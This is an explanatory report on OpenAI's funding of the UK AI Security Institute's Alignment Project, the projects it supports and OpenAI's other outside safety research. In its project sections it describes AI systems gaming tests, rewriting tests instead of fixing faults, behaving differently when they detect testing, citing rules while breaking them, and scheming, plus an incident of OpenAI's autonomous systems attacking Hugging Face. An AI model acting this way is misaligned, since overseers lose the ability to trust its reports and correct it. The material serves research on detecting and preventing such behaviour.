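The grant's effect also depends on what AISI had decided before OpenAI's money arrived. If AISI had chosen 33 projects in November and kept a reserve list, the February money funded projects that AISI would otherwise have rejected, as OpenAI described. But AISI might already have approved about 60 because it expected DSIT to cover the difference. In that case, OpenAI's £5.6 million would have saved the ministry that amount, and the grant's real effect would be whatever DSIT did with the savings. The three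 months between the planned decisions and the announcement are consistent with both possibilities, and also with AISI taking longer than it expected to process 800 applications.

Some of the research might have happened without a grant, because some theoretical work needs little more than a professor's time, which a university already pays for. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold senior chairs at Yale and MIT, could probably have written at least some of their papers on AI and incentives anyway. The work of the ELLIS Institute's five full-time researchers is more likely to have gone much more slowly without a grant, or not to have happened at all.

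AISI's criteria for the Alignment Project did not include whether the research would happen without the grant. Another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, does ask for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to AISI's *Grants*. Applicants to the Alignment Project only had to explain in their budget why they needed the money, and they could combine it with other funding if they declared it.

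Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's money paid for 12 projects. Without it, other backers would have funded three of them, and three of the remaining teams would have found grants elsewhere. OpenAI would then have added six projects to the field, half the number it paid for. Its funding of the other six would also have freed other funders' money for something else, so the total effect would be between six and 12 projects.

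The extra projects may also be weaker than the average one. If AISI funded the best proposals first, the additional money went to lower-ranked ones, although these had still passed all five criteria. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which at the average grant would have cost about £18 million, more than three times OpenAI's contribution. If they failed for lack of money, the fund could have made good use of several more donations this size. But another donor would have added little if AISI rejected them on quality, because the fund had then nearly run out of proposals worth supporting. AISI did not publish the panel's scores with its announcement.

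No complete public list matches funders to projects. CIFAR has said that it supports four, and the ELLIS Institute names DSIT as the funder of its project, which accounts for five of the 60. The four Canadian projects probably received the least OpenAI money, since Canada had set aside money for its own researchers in 2025. The ELLIS grant is harder to interpret because, if OpenAI's money reaches researchers through DSIT, they might well name DSIT as their funder without knowing that the money came from OpenAI.

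A full list would show which subjects, countries and types of organisation OpenAI supports, and which grantees might be subject to its terms. It would not show which projects, if any, would have gone unfunded without OpenAI's money. If OpenAI paid for the top-ranked project, DSIT could use the savings to fund the lowest-ranked one, which would then exist because of OpenAI. Identifying such projects would require the panel's ranking and a record of what AISI intended to fund before February.

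OpenAI's money most likely added projects to the first round, but fewer than a dozen that would otherwise not have happened at all. The fund grew by £12 million when OpenAI joined, and by August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that the whole £27 million and more went to first-round projects, so AISI is unlikely to have set aside an equivalent sum for later.

### What happened to the second round?

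When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it wrote that applications for the next round "will open this summer". By March, *Our priority research areas*, AISI's page for prospective applicants, used the slightly weaker wording that applications were "expected to reopen in summer 2026".

By August, AISI had changed the fund's home page to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to run "further academic grant programs" and referred researchers to its general grants page for news.

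AISI gave no reason for the change on the home page. It published more than 30 blog posts between the February announcement and 26 October, but none explained the change or announced a second round or a new call for alignment research. Two of the backers that joined in February, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, made new agreements with AISI in May. These cover testing, safeguards and related research rather than grants, but they make a falling-out among the backers seem an unlikely explanation.

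Staffing is a better one, since Geoffrey Irving and several of his colleagues left AISI for Resolution. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), published in May, he gave family reasons for leaving, said he would stay on as an adviser, and invited experienced research directors to apply for his job. Resolution's launch post followed in June and named two more founders from AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau.

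The Alignment Project depends heavily on people like them. A Research Sponsor worked with each of the 101 shortlisted applicants, and monthly calls with 60 projects come to 720 calls a year. A depleted team would have struggled to keep this up while reading another 800 applications. Still, the evidence is circumstantial, since Irving did not mention the second round in his essay and Resolution did not connect its launch with the fund's future.

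Lack of money may be part or all of the reason the second round was cancelled. The first round used up the £27 million, and neither the British government nor any other backer has announced a contribution to a second. OpenAI's grant was for the first round only, so, judging by its announcement, the cancellation leaves none of its $7.5 million without a purpose.

Unsuccessful applicants are the most affected. AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and try again in a future round. More than 740 applications were unsuccessful, including the 41 that had already been through a month of work with a sponsor. Existing grantees are also affected, because there is now no second competition in which to propose the next stage of their work. AISI said they could ask for more money if a project needed it, but did not guarantee they would get it.

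The alternative grants are smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits between £50,000 and £200,000, at most a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual limit. Its priorities include cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI, although it also considers other work on safe AI. The fund may not be open, because in May 2026 the grants page still advertised a webinar from June 2025.

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project may fund outside researchers again. The nonprofit Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its guaranteed $108 million includes a "small regranting budget", which it will divide between alignment research elsewhere and shared infrastructure for the field. It has not said how large that budget is or how researchers could apply.

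## What research does the fund pay for, and what has it produced?

The Alignment Project funds research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out harmful actions they attempt, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI organised its research agenda by academic discipline so that an economist or a mathematician could go straight to the questions in their own field. The agenda runs roughly from theory to experiment, starting with information theory, cryptography and computational complexity, followed by economics, learning theory and cognitive science, and ending with practical work on training, testing and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

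AISI told applicants not to read anything into the length of each part, because length mostly reflected what its own staff and collaborators had worked on. It also invited ideas from outside the list. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, an introduction for alignment researchers, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This helps explain why a fund concerned with language models has so many economists, statisticians and physicists.

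### The portfolio

The 60 projects span eight countries, according to the UK government. AISI published a list of awardees and described three of the projects in some detail. CIFAR and the ELLIS Institute have described five more between them. Stanford's management science and engineering department (MS&E) adds two in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) announced another in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). The table lists these 11 projects.

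| Project | Institution | Main field | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning | Canada |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale, MIT | Economics | US |
| More predictable training | Stanford | Physics | US |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | Mathematical modelling | US |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | Statistics | US |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions | TSE, Northwestern | Economics | France, US |
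| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Toronto | Game theory | Canada |
| Corrective training after release | Alberta | Statistics | Canada |
| Simulated physics data | Toronto | Physics | Canada |
| Measuring rare failures | Alberta | Statistics | Canada |
| Models' awareness of being tested | ELLIS Institute | Machine learning | Germany |

Economics and game theory account for three of the 11 projects, statistics for three, and physics for two. Stanford has three projects, and Benjamin Van Roy, a professor there, works on two of them. The 11 are not a random sample of the 60. AISI picked its three to show the range of the portfolio, and Canada looks prominent partly because CIFAR announced all four projects it supports.

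### How debate lets a weak judge check a stronger AI

AI debate is the best-developed example of what complexity theory can offer alignment, although none of the 11 projects is about it. Geoffrey Irving, who led the team behind the fund, proposed the idea in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. If the rules are right, the judge only has to understand the last small point they disagree on.

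For example, suppose one AI, the defender, states the total of 1,024 numbers, and a second AI, the challenger, disputes it. The judge doesn't have time to add up all the numbers.

1. The defender states a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the disputed total.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must also be wrong. The challenger picks that half.
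3. The defender splits the chosen half again, and they continue in the same way.
4. After ten rounds only one number is left. The judge looks it up, and the defender wins if the stated figure is correct.

The judge does ten small additions and looks up one number instead of doing 1,023 additions. An honest defender whose original total is correct always wins, because the challenger has no wrong half to pick.

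The 2018 result covers a much larger set of problems. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, P is a rough stand-in for what a human judge could work out alone. With evidence from a single AI, the judge can also check answers to many harder problems. For example, a school timetable with no clashes may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. With two ideal debaters, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain how each further round of argument and reply extends what the judge can check.

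The weakness of this result is that it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the list example, the challenger has to know which half is wrong. That is easy for sums, but a dishonest AI could answer a scientific question with a long argument in which everyone suspects an error but nobody can find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2020 analysis by Beth Barnes and adds that a 2024 protocol avoided it, but only for a limited class of problems.

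Irving and several colleagues published a broader solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true, so it does not have to locate the error. According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, as long as the argument is stable. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion.

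This guarantee had two limitations. It held only on average over many questions, so the judge could still get some of them wrong. The honest side's winning strategy could also depend in complicated ways on what its opponent did.

Li and colleagues removed both limitations in October 2026 for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI defends a claim that is true if most of the relevant published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding one that doesn't support the claim. After ten independent picks, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

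Now suppose the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn the conclusion, but a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding that error. Under the new rules, the challenger can object that the argument is too fragile, and the defender loses immediately. This rule seems sensible when each step depends on a human's fuzzy judgment.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under these rules. In the first case, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second case, ρ is 50. If the challenger picks a claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, it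 has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an error.

A real argument would have several layers, because each paper relies on claims of its own. With d layers, the chance of following an error all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three layers, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. If there were 99 smaller claims at each step, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 claims.

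Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only to answer questions. Further progress would therefore require knowing something about how people reach their judgments. This is one reason for a fund interested in debate to also support cognitive science, and AISI's agenda includes research on systematic human error.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

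*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a paper with an author at DSIT, measures oversight of a debate by the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect. It finds that this number can be small even for complex tasks, though a judge who makes only a few decisions has to get them right.

Lechner and colleagues studied what happens when AI systems learn from such a judge. Suppose a system would make d mistakes before learning the right answers from a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the system sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong answers cause only about k extra mistakes over a long run. Debate is therefore much more sensitive to errors, and the problem gets worse as the subject gets harder to learn.

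They also found that competition between debaters can hinder learning. In one constructed example, two debaters that each pursue their own best strategy propose the wrong answer in half of all rounds, however long they continue, while two that cooperate to learn what the judge believes make at most one mistake. The example is deliberately extreme and does not show that cooperation is usually better. Lechner and colleagues had support from ARIA, Coefficient Giving and Canadian research funders, among others, but did not credit the Alignment Project.

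### Scientist AI

Of the 11 projects, LawZero's is the most similar to debate, since one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In debate, the two systems compete to persuade a human, whereas LawZero's checker is supposed to have no stake in the outcome. LawZero's components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.

The other main part of the project is about the data the system learns from. A language model normally learns to predict text from the web, where facts, opinions, jokes and advertising are mixed together. LawZero is developing what it calls a "contextualization" system, which records where each piece of text came from and how much to trust it. The sentence "this supplement cures insomnia" would then count as evidence that a particular seller made the claim, and only weakly as evidence that the supplement works.

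An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the supplement has a 10% chance of working, and each independent report of success is three times as likely if it works as if it doesn't. The model finds ten favourable web pages, nine of them copied from the same press release.

| How the model treats the ten pages | Independent reports | Probability that the supplement works |
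|---|---|---|
| As ten separate reports | 10 | 99.98% |
| As one press release and one other report | 2 | 50% |

The same records might keep a model from learning bad behaviour. Text written by people contains a good deal of manipulation and threats, and a model may be less likely to imitate them if it treats the text as a description of how some people behave. The UK AI Security Institute lists preventing such behaviour as one of the system's purposes.

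It is less clear whether the checker would make the whole system safe. The checker can only assess the hypotheses it receives, so if the other component never proposes the correct explanation, it may approve the best of a bad set. Readable messages also have limits, because two components that exchange long passages of text could reveal information that should have stayed private. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that honest arguments can do this even when they follow the rules.

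### Incentives and information

Economists have studied for decades how to get good results from people who have their own goals and know things others don't, a problem similar to alignment. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying two parts of this work to AI.

Mechanism design means choosing rules so that people who follow their own interests do what the designer wants. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Somebody who thinks a painting is worth £100 can't do better than bid £100. With a lower bid they might lose a painting they could have bought for less than £100, and with a higher bid they might have to pay more than £100. Economists call honest bidding a dominant strategy because it is best whatever the other bidders do. Li and colleagues proved that honesty is also a dominant strategy in their version of debate.

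Information design changes what people know without changing the rules. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the standard example in 2011. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. If an investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. But suppose the prosecutor can choose an investigation that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 defendants reported guilty are then actually guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

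| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Always finds the truth | 30 | 0 |
| Chosen by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 |

The prosecutor doubles the number of convictions by choosing what the judge learns, even though the prosecutor never lies and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the share of guilty defendants divided by the judge's threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge insisted on 90% certainty, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions, only about three of them of innocent people.

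An AI system that chooses which tests to run on its own work is in a position similar to the prosecutor's. If training has rewarded it for getting approval, it could pick the tests that produce the most approvals without ever reporting a false result. The example suggests that its supervisor should either choose the tests or set a very high standard for approval.

Developers can also use information design on the AI. A developer can make an AI system forget things, which no employer can do with a person, so Bergemann and Morris plan to study what they call memory design. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system gains 1 point by cutting a corner on a real task and loses 5 points by doing so in a test, and that one task in five is a test. If it can't tell them apart, cutting corners has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2 points, so it does better by behaving well.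 If it remembers enough about earlier tests to recognise new ones, it can behave well in tests and cut corners in the other 80% of tasks.

The project's remaining topic is how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but developers partly create an AI system's preferences through training, and its users may then change them. Rules that work for one version of a model might fail for the next. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the part of the agenda that covers this work, UK AISI therefore asked for methods that would keep working as AI capabilities improve.

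Two other grants use similar tools. Alex Smolin of TSE and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University are studying misalignment, robustness and trust in the design of interactions between people and AI. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on bad behaviour when several AI agents work together. Conventional security rules may not be enough then, because each agent could follow its instructions while the group produces a result nobody wanted.

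### A more predictable way to train models

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project concerns the training process. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. It helps to imagine a landscape in which each location is one possible set of parameters and the height is the loss. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly takes a step downhill:

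θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇V(θ(old))

Here θ is the set of parameters, V is the loss, ∇V is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The process settles in one of many valleys of the loss, depending on the starting point, the step size and the order of the training data. Nobody has a general formula for the probability of reaching a given valley.

Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, treats the parameters as the position of a particle that moves without friction. Under the laws of motion they chose, the particle slows down as the loss falls, so it spends most of its time where the loss is low. An ordinary ball rolling without friction would be a poor way to find a low point, because it moves fastest at the bottom of a valley and soon leaves.

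A simplified version shows why the odds are predictable. Let the particle have momentum p and a fixed energy

E = V(θ)|p|²

where V is zero at the best possible loss. The laws of motion then give the particle a speed of 2√(EV), which shrinks towards zero as the loss does. If its path is chaotic enough, it eventually visits all the states with energy E evenly. Physicists make the same assumption when they calculate the behaviour of a gas in a sealed box. For a model with n parameters, the probability of finding the particle near a given θ is then

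P(θ) ∝ V(θ)^(−n/2)

The formula follows from counting the available states. When V is low, |p| has to be high to keep E fixed, and a large momentum can be arranged among n directions in more ways than a small one. Low-loss locations therefore have more states, so the particle spends more time at them.

Suppose a model has ten parameters, and two equally large regions of the landscape have losses of 0.1 and 0.2. The particle is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to be in the lower-loss region. If the higher-loss region were 32 times as large as the other, the particle would be equally likely to be in either.

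Silverstein and Ganguli hope to use this kind of control to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. For the software-repair model described earlier, the simple solution is to rewrite the tests, and the complex one is to fix the fault. If both have the same loss, but the region for rewriting tests is three times as large, the model has a 75% chance of learning to rewrite them. With ten parameters, a penalty that raised the loss in that region by 25% would make the odds about even, and the developer could calculate this before training.

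The developer needs a penalty that can distinguish the two solutions, but if one were easy to write, ordinary training could use it too. With ECD, the developer could also predict how large the penalty must be, but this requires estimating the size of each region, which is hard for a model with billions of parameters.

The formula also applies only if the particle has time to explore. This is presumably why the project includes a change to attention, the part of a transformer (the design behind most language models) that determines which words are relevant to each other. Attention compares two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, and rotating both sets in the same way leaves the result unchanged. In frictionless physics, a symmetry like this keeps some quantity constant, such as a planet's angular momentum, which restricts where the particle can go. Breaking the symmetry would remove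 the restriction. The team plans to test whether the change speeds up training and whether ECD works at a meaningful scale.

### Preferences, rare failures and tests

Most of the other projects are about what developers can learn from the data they have. At Stanford, the statistician John Duchi leads (Mis)aligned Preferences, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. They are studying what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Collecting more of the usual data may not help. Suppose 60% of raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a correct one. Going from 100 ratings to 10,000 cuts the margin of error on that figure from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but a model trained on the larger sample would still learn that people prefer flattery.

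Van Roy's own project, A Mathematical Model of Misalignment, is more abstract. Stanford MS&E says it aims to develop a general model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. Researchers disagree a lot about how likely this is, and a precise model could at least show which assumptions they disagree about.

Bei Jiang's work on rare failures has a more immediate use. If a model fails dangerously once in a million requests, a developer who tests it on 100,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A service that handles a billion requests a day would have about 1,000 such failures daily. Amii (2026), Jiang's research institute in Alberta, says she will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

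One well-known tool of this kind, splitting, divides a rare event into more common stages. For example, one request in 100 might get a model to start discussing a forbidden subject, one in 100 of those conversations might reach technical details, and one in 100 of those might produce something dangerous. A developer can estimate each rate from about 10,000 tests, starting each stage from conversations that passed the previous one, and multiply the three rates to get one in a million. That takes about 30,000 tests, while a developer testing directly would need about three million to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. The method requires stages that lead to the failure, and it could miss a strange prompt that causes the failure in a single step.

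For his project, Linglong Kong is looking for statistical methods that need only a small number of examples to correct models already in use. If such corrections are unreliable, models will need more fundamental safeguards.

Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is studying whether models learn the true process that produced their data or only a good imitation of it. This is difficult to tell when a model learns from web text, because nobody knows the true process. Kahn will use simulated data from high-energy physics, where researchers know the underlying quantities because they put them into the simulation. They can then check whether a model has found those quantities, and how this changes as the model and the amount of data grow.

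This testing is less useful if models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The ELLIS Institute team plans to measure this test awareness and find ways to reduce it. Its tools will include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. The team will also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity and try to change the model's behaviour by altering that activity. It has promised to release the results as open source.

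### The first results

Most of the projects are still under way. AISI planned to make its funding decisions in November 2025, and the grants whose length is public last one or two years, so the ELLIS Institute's team, for example, should be working until about early 2028. A theoretical paper can easily take a year to write, so the fund is unlikely to have many publications by December 2026.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It is an experimental study of a method of teaching models good behaviour. Most of the team work at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and one author is at Resolution.

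Developers usually train a language model on a huge quantity of general text and then on examples of how to respond to users. Alignment midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model reads many documents about the principles it should follow. The hope is that it will apply these principles in situations that the later examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this on openly available models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, and used up to a billion tokens of midtraining text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

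The researchers invented a world in which an AI system chooses ships for trading runs. They gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and gave others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so neither group could tell from the examples which motive was right. They tested the models on cases where the two led to different choices.

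The midtraining worked well at first. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Subject of the midtraining | Choices that matched it, with no conflicting examples | Choices that matched it, with 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

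The conflicting examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, while the midtraining had used 190 million. The models still talked about the charter much as before. In ordinary conversation, the model that now usually chose profit could recite the rules, and it endorsed them about as often as the model that followed them. A developer who only asked a model about its values would have missed the change in its behavior.

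In another experiment, the researchers taught all seven rules in midtraining but gave later examples of only five. The models learned those five fully. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the midtraining documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. This is discouraging because midtraining's main attraction is that it might teach behaviour developers can't demonstrate.

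The type of later training also mattered. With a different model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

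These results are also relevant to two of the fund's other projects. Kong hopes to correct models with few examples, and 164 were enough to change behaviour here, but a few bad examples could presumably undo a correction as quickly. LawZero wants people to be able to inspect its system's reasoning, but a readable explanation is not enough, because a model can cite a rule and then break it.

The study is limited by its artificial trading world and by its use of only about a tenth of the data in a standard public recipe for the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The researchers also worked from public descriptions of midtraining, and acknowledged that frontier labs may do it differently. Baines and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, in which some effects of midtraining survived later training. The two findings are compatible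 if the later training in Anthropic's study contained few examples that conflicted with the principles.

Bergemann and his colleagues have also written a paper this year on mechanism design for alignment and control. That is almost the title of their grant, so the grant probably supported the work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes the paper as a study of how to encourage honesty and obedience in AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown.

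## How does the grant compare with OpenAI's other support for outside safety research?

Before OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it had helped pay for at least two programmes of outside safety research, both launched in late 2023. In the nine months after the grant, it announced a fellowship, a contribution to research on AI and children, and an arrangement for outside evaluators to work inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation is also building a safety programme with a much larger budget.

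### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In mid-2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. That December, it offered outsiders money to work on the same problem. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the call for applications, announced a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

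One of the main subjects was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Suppose a small model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and researchers train a larger model on those answers. The larger model will also score about 80% if it copies the mistakes, but it can score higher if it learns the intended task. Researchers hope that people could supervise a superhuman AI in a similar way.

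The programme also covered interpretability and scalable oversight, according to *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), a For Our Posterity post by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the programme. Scalable oversight means helping a supervisor judge work that would otherwise be too hard to check. Debate is one such method, and it later appeared in AISI's agenda too. OpenAI did not require previous experience in alignment, and AISI also welcomed newcomers.

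OpenAI probably paid for at most half of the programme, or $5 million. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the money came from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the grants. Aschenbrenner thanked Schmidt for his support, which fits the comment but doesn't confirm the proportion.

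Applications closed on 18 February 2024. Three months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The grantees therefore had little time to work with the people who had designed the programme and were probably the most likely to use their results inside OpenAI.

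OpenAI had also promised the Superalignment team 20% of its compute over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. That promise was for research inside the company and had no published dollar value, so it can't be compared directly with the $7.5 million. The team's closure does show one advantage of funding an outside body, because a company can end an internal programme by reorganising its staff but can't easily recover a grant it has already paid. That advantage is smaller if OpenAI is paying the Alignment Project in instalments.

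OpenAI later also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the month of the grant. The Next Web describes Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment and says that by early 2026 most of the people associated with safety oversight had left or moved into roles with undefined responsibilities.

There isn't much evidence that OpenAI was replacing its own alignment researchers with cheaper outside ones, though the timing might suggest it. The Alignment Project's grantees have no special access to unreleased models, so they could not do most of an internal team's work. OpenAI also continued to publish alignment research. Still, the history is a reason for caution about OpenAI's description of the grant as a complement to its internal work, because outsiders can't easily tell how much internal work there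 is.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund also dates from late 2023. Its company backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. Together, the funders provided over $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which gives no breakdown by donor. All four companies except Google now also support the Alignment Project.

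The fund made an initial set of grants and later gave more than $5 million to another 11 organisations, which it chose from over 100 proposals. At least five of the 11 projects concern biological or cyber threats. The California Institute of Technology, for instance, is using AI to detect protein-based biological threats, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

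Other grants are closer to alignment. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The monitors are "black box", meaning they assess what an AI agent does and writes, not its internal activity. The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents use sanctions to regulate each other, which would also have suited the Alignment Project's game theory agenda.

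These projects received an average of about $455,000, compared with about $600,000 for projects funded by the Alignment Project. The figures are reasonably comparable because both are averages over whole sets of grants, although the Alignment Project may also provide computing credits.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, originally managed the AI Safety Fund, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, then took over the fund and said it would spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. The change appears to have had more to do with Meridian's closure than with any wish for control, but it still brought the fund closer to the companies.

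### The Safety Fellowship

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to apply for a new Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI reviews the applications itself. Fellows get a monthly stipend, compute support, credits for using OpenAI's models and a mentor from the company, but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, California.

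Each fellow must produce something substantial by the end of the programme, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It is still under way, so it is too early to expect results. Five months is a short time for original research, so the fellows will probably finish more datasets and benchmarks than new theories. OpenAI said it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" work, and its priorities include safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents, privacy and severe misuse.

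OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had removed safety from the list of most significant activities in its tax filings. Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. OpenAI must have planned the fellowship well before the article appeared, since the program already had dates, an application form and a workspace. But it may have known the article was coming and timed the announcement in response.

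OpenAI's announcement does not state how much the fellowship costs. If the rate matched the 2023 student fellowships, at $150,000 a year, a fellowship of this length would cost about $60,000, and OpenAI would need about 125 fellows to spend $7.5 million. If every fellow also used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, 100 working days would add $240,000 per fellow at list prices. About 25 fellows would then cost $7.5 million, including compute. OpenAI probably does not give fellows that much in credits, which would cost the company less than the list price anyway.

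### Research on AI and children

In November 2026, OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network that studies the effects of AI on children. The network belongs to the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, whose charter OpenAI signed at the Paris Peace Forum. The money will help researchers develop shared tools for measuring risks and opportunities, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

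This is safety research in a broad sense, but most of it is probably not alignment research. The same is true of the mental health grants that critics called "grantwashing". A chatbot could do what its developer intended and still be bad for a child who spends six hours a day talking to it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that the teams doing the child safety research keep control of their conclusions, and that the network will publish results even if they are negative or inconclusive. The Alignment Project made no such general promise to its applicants. But OpenAI has not named the child safety teams or explained how the network will divide the money, whereas AISI had already chosen its 60 projects when OpenAI's grant became public.

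### The embedded assessments

OpenAI has also given outside organisations access to its models, beginning in 2023, when independent evaluators tested early versions of GPT-4 before its release. For GPT-5, the tests covered areas including deception, cyber-attacks and planning laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026, the company agreed to let four organisations examine how it trains, tests and monitors models internally, in what it calls embedded assessments.

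In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators extensive access, as Anthropic had just said it would. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

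OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations on 16 November:

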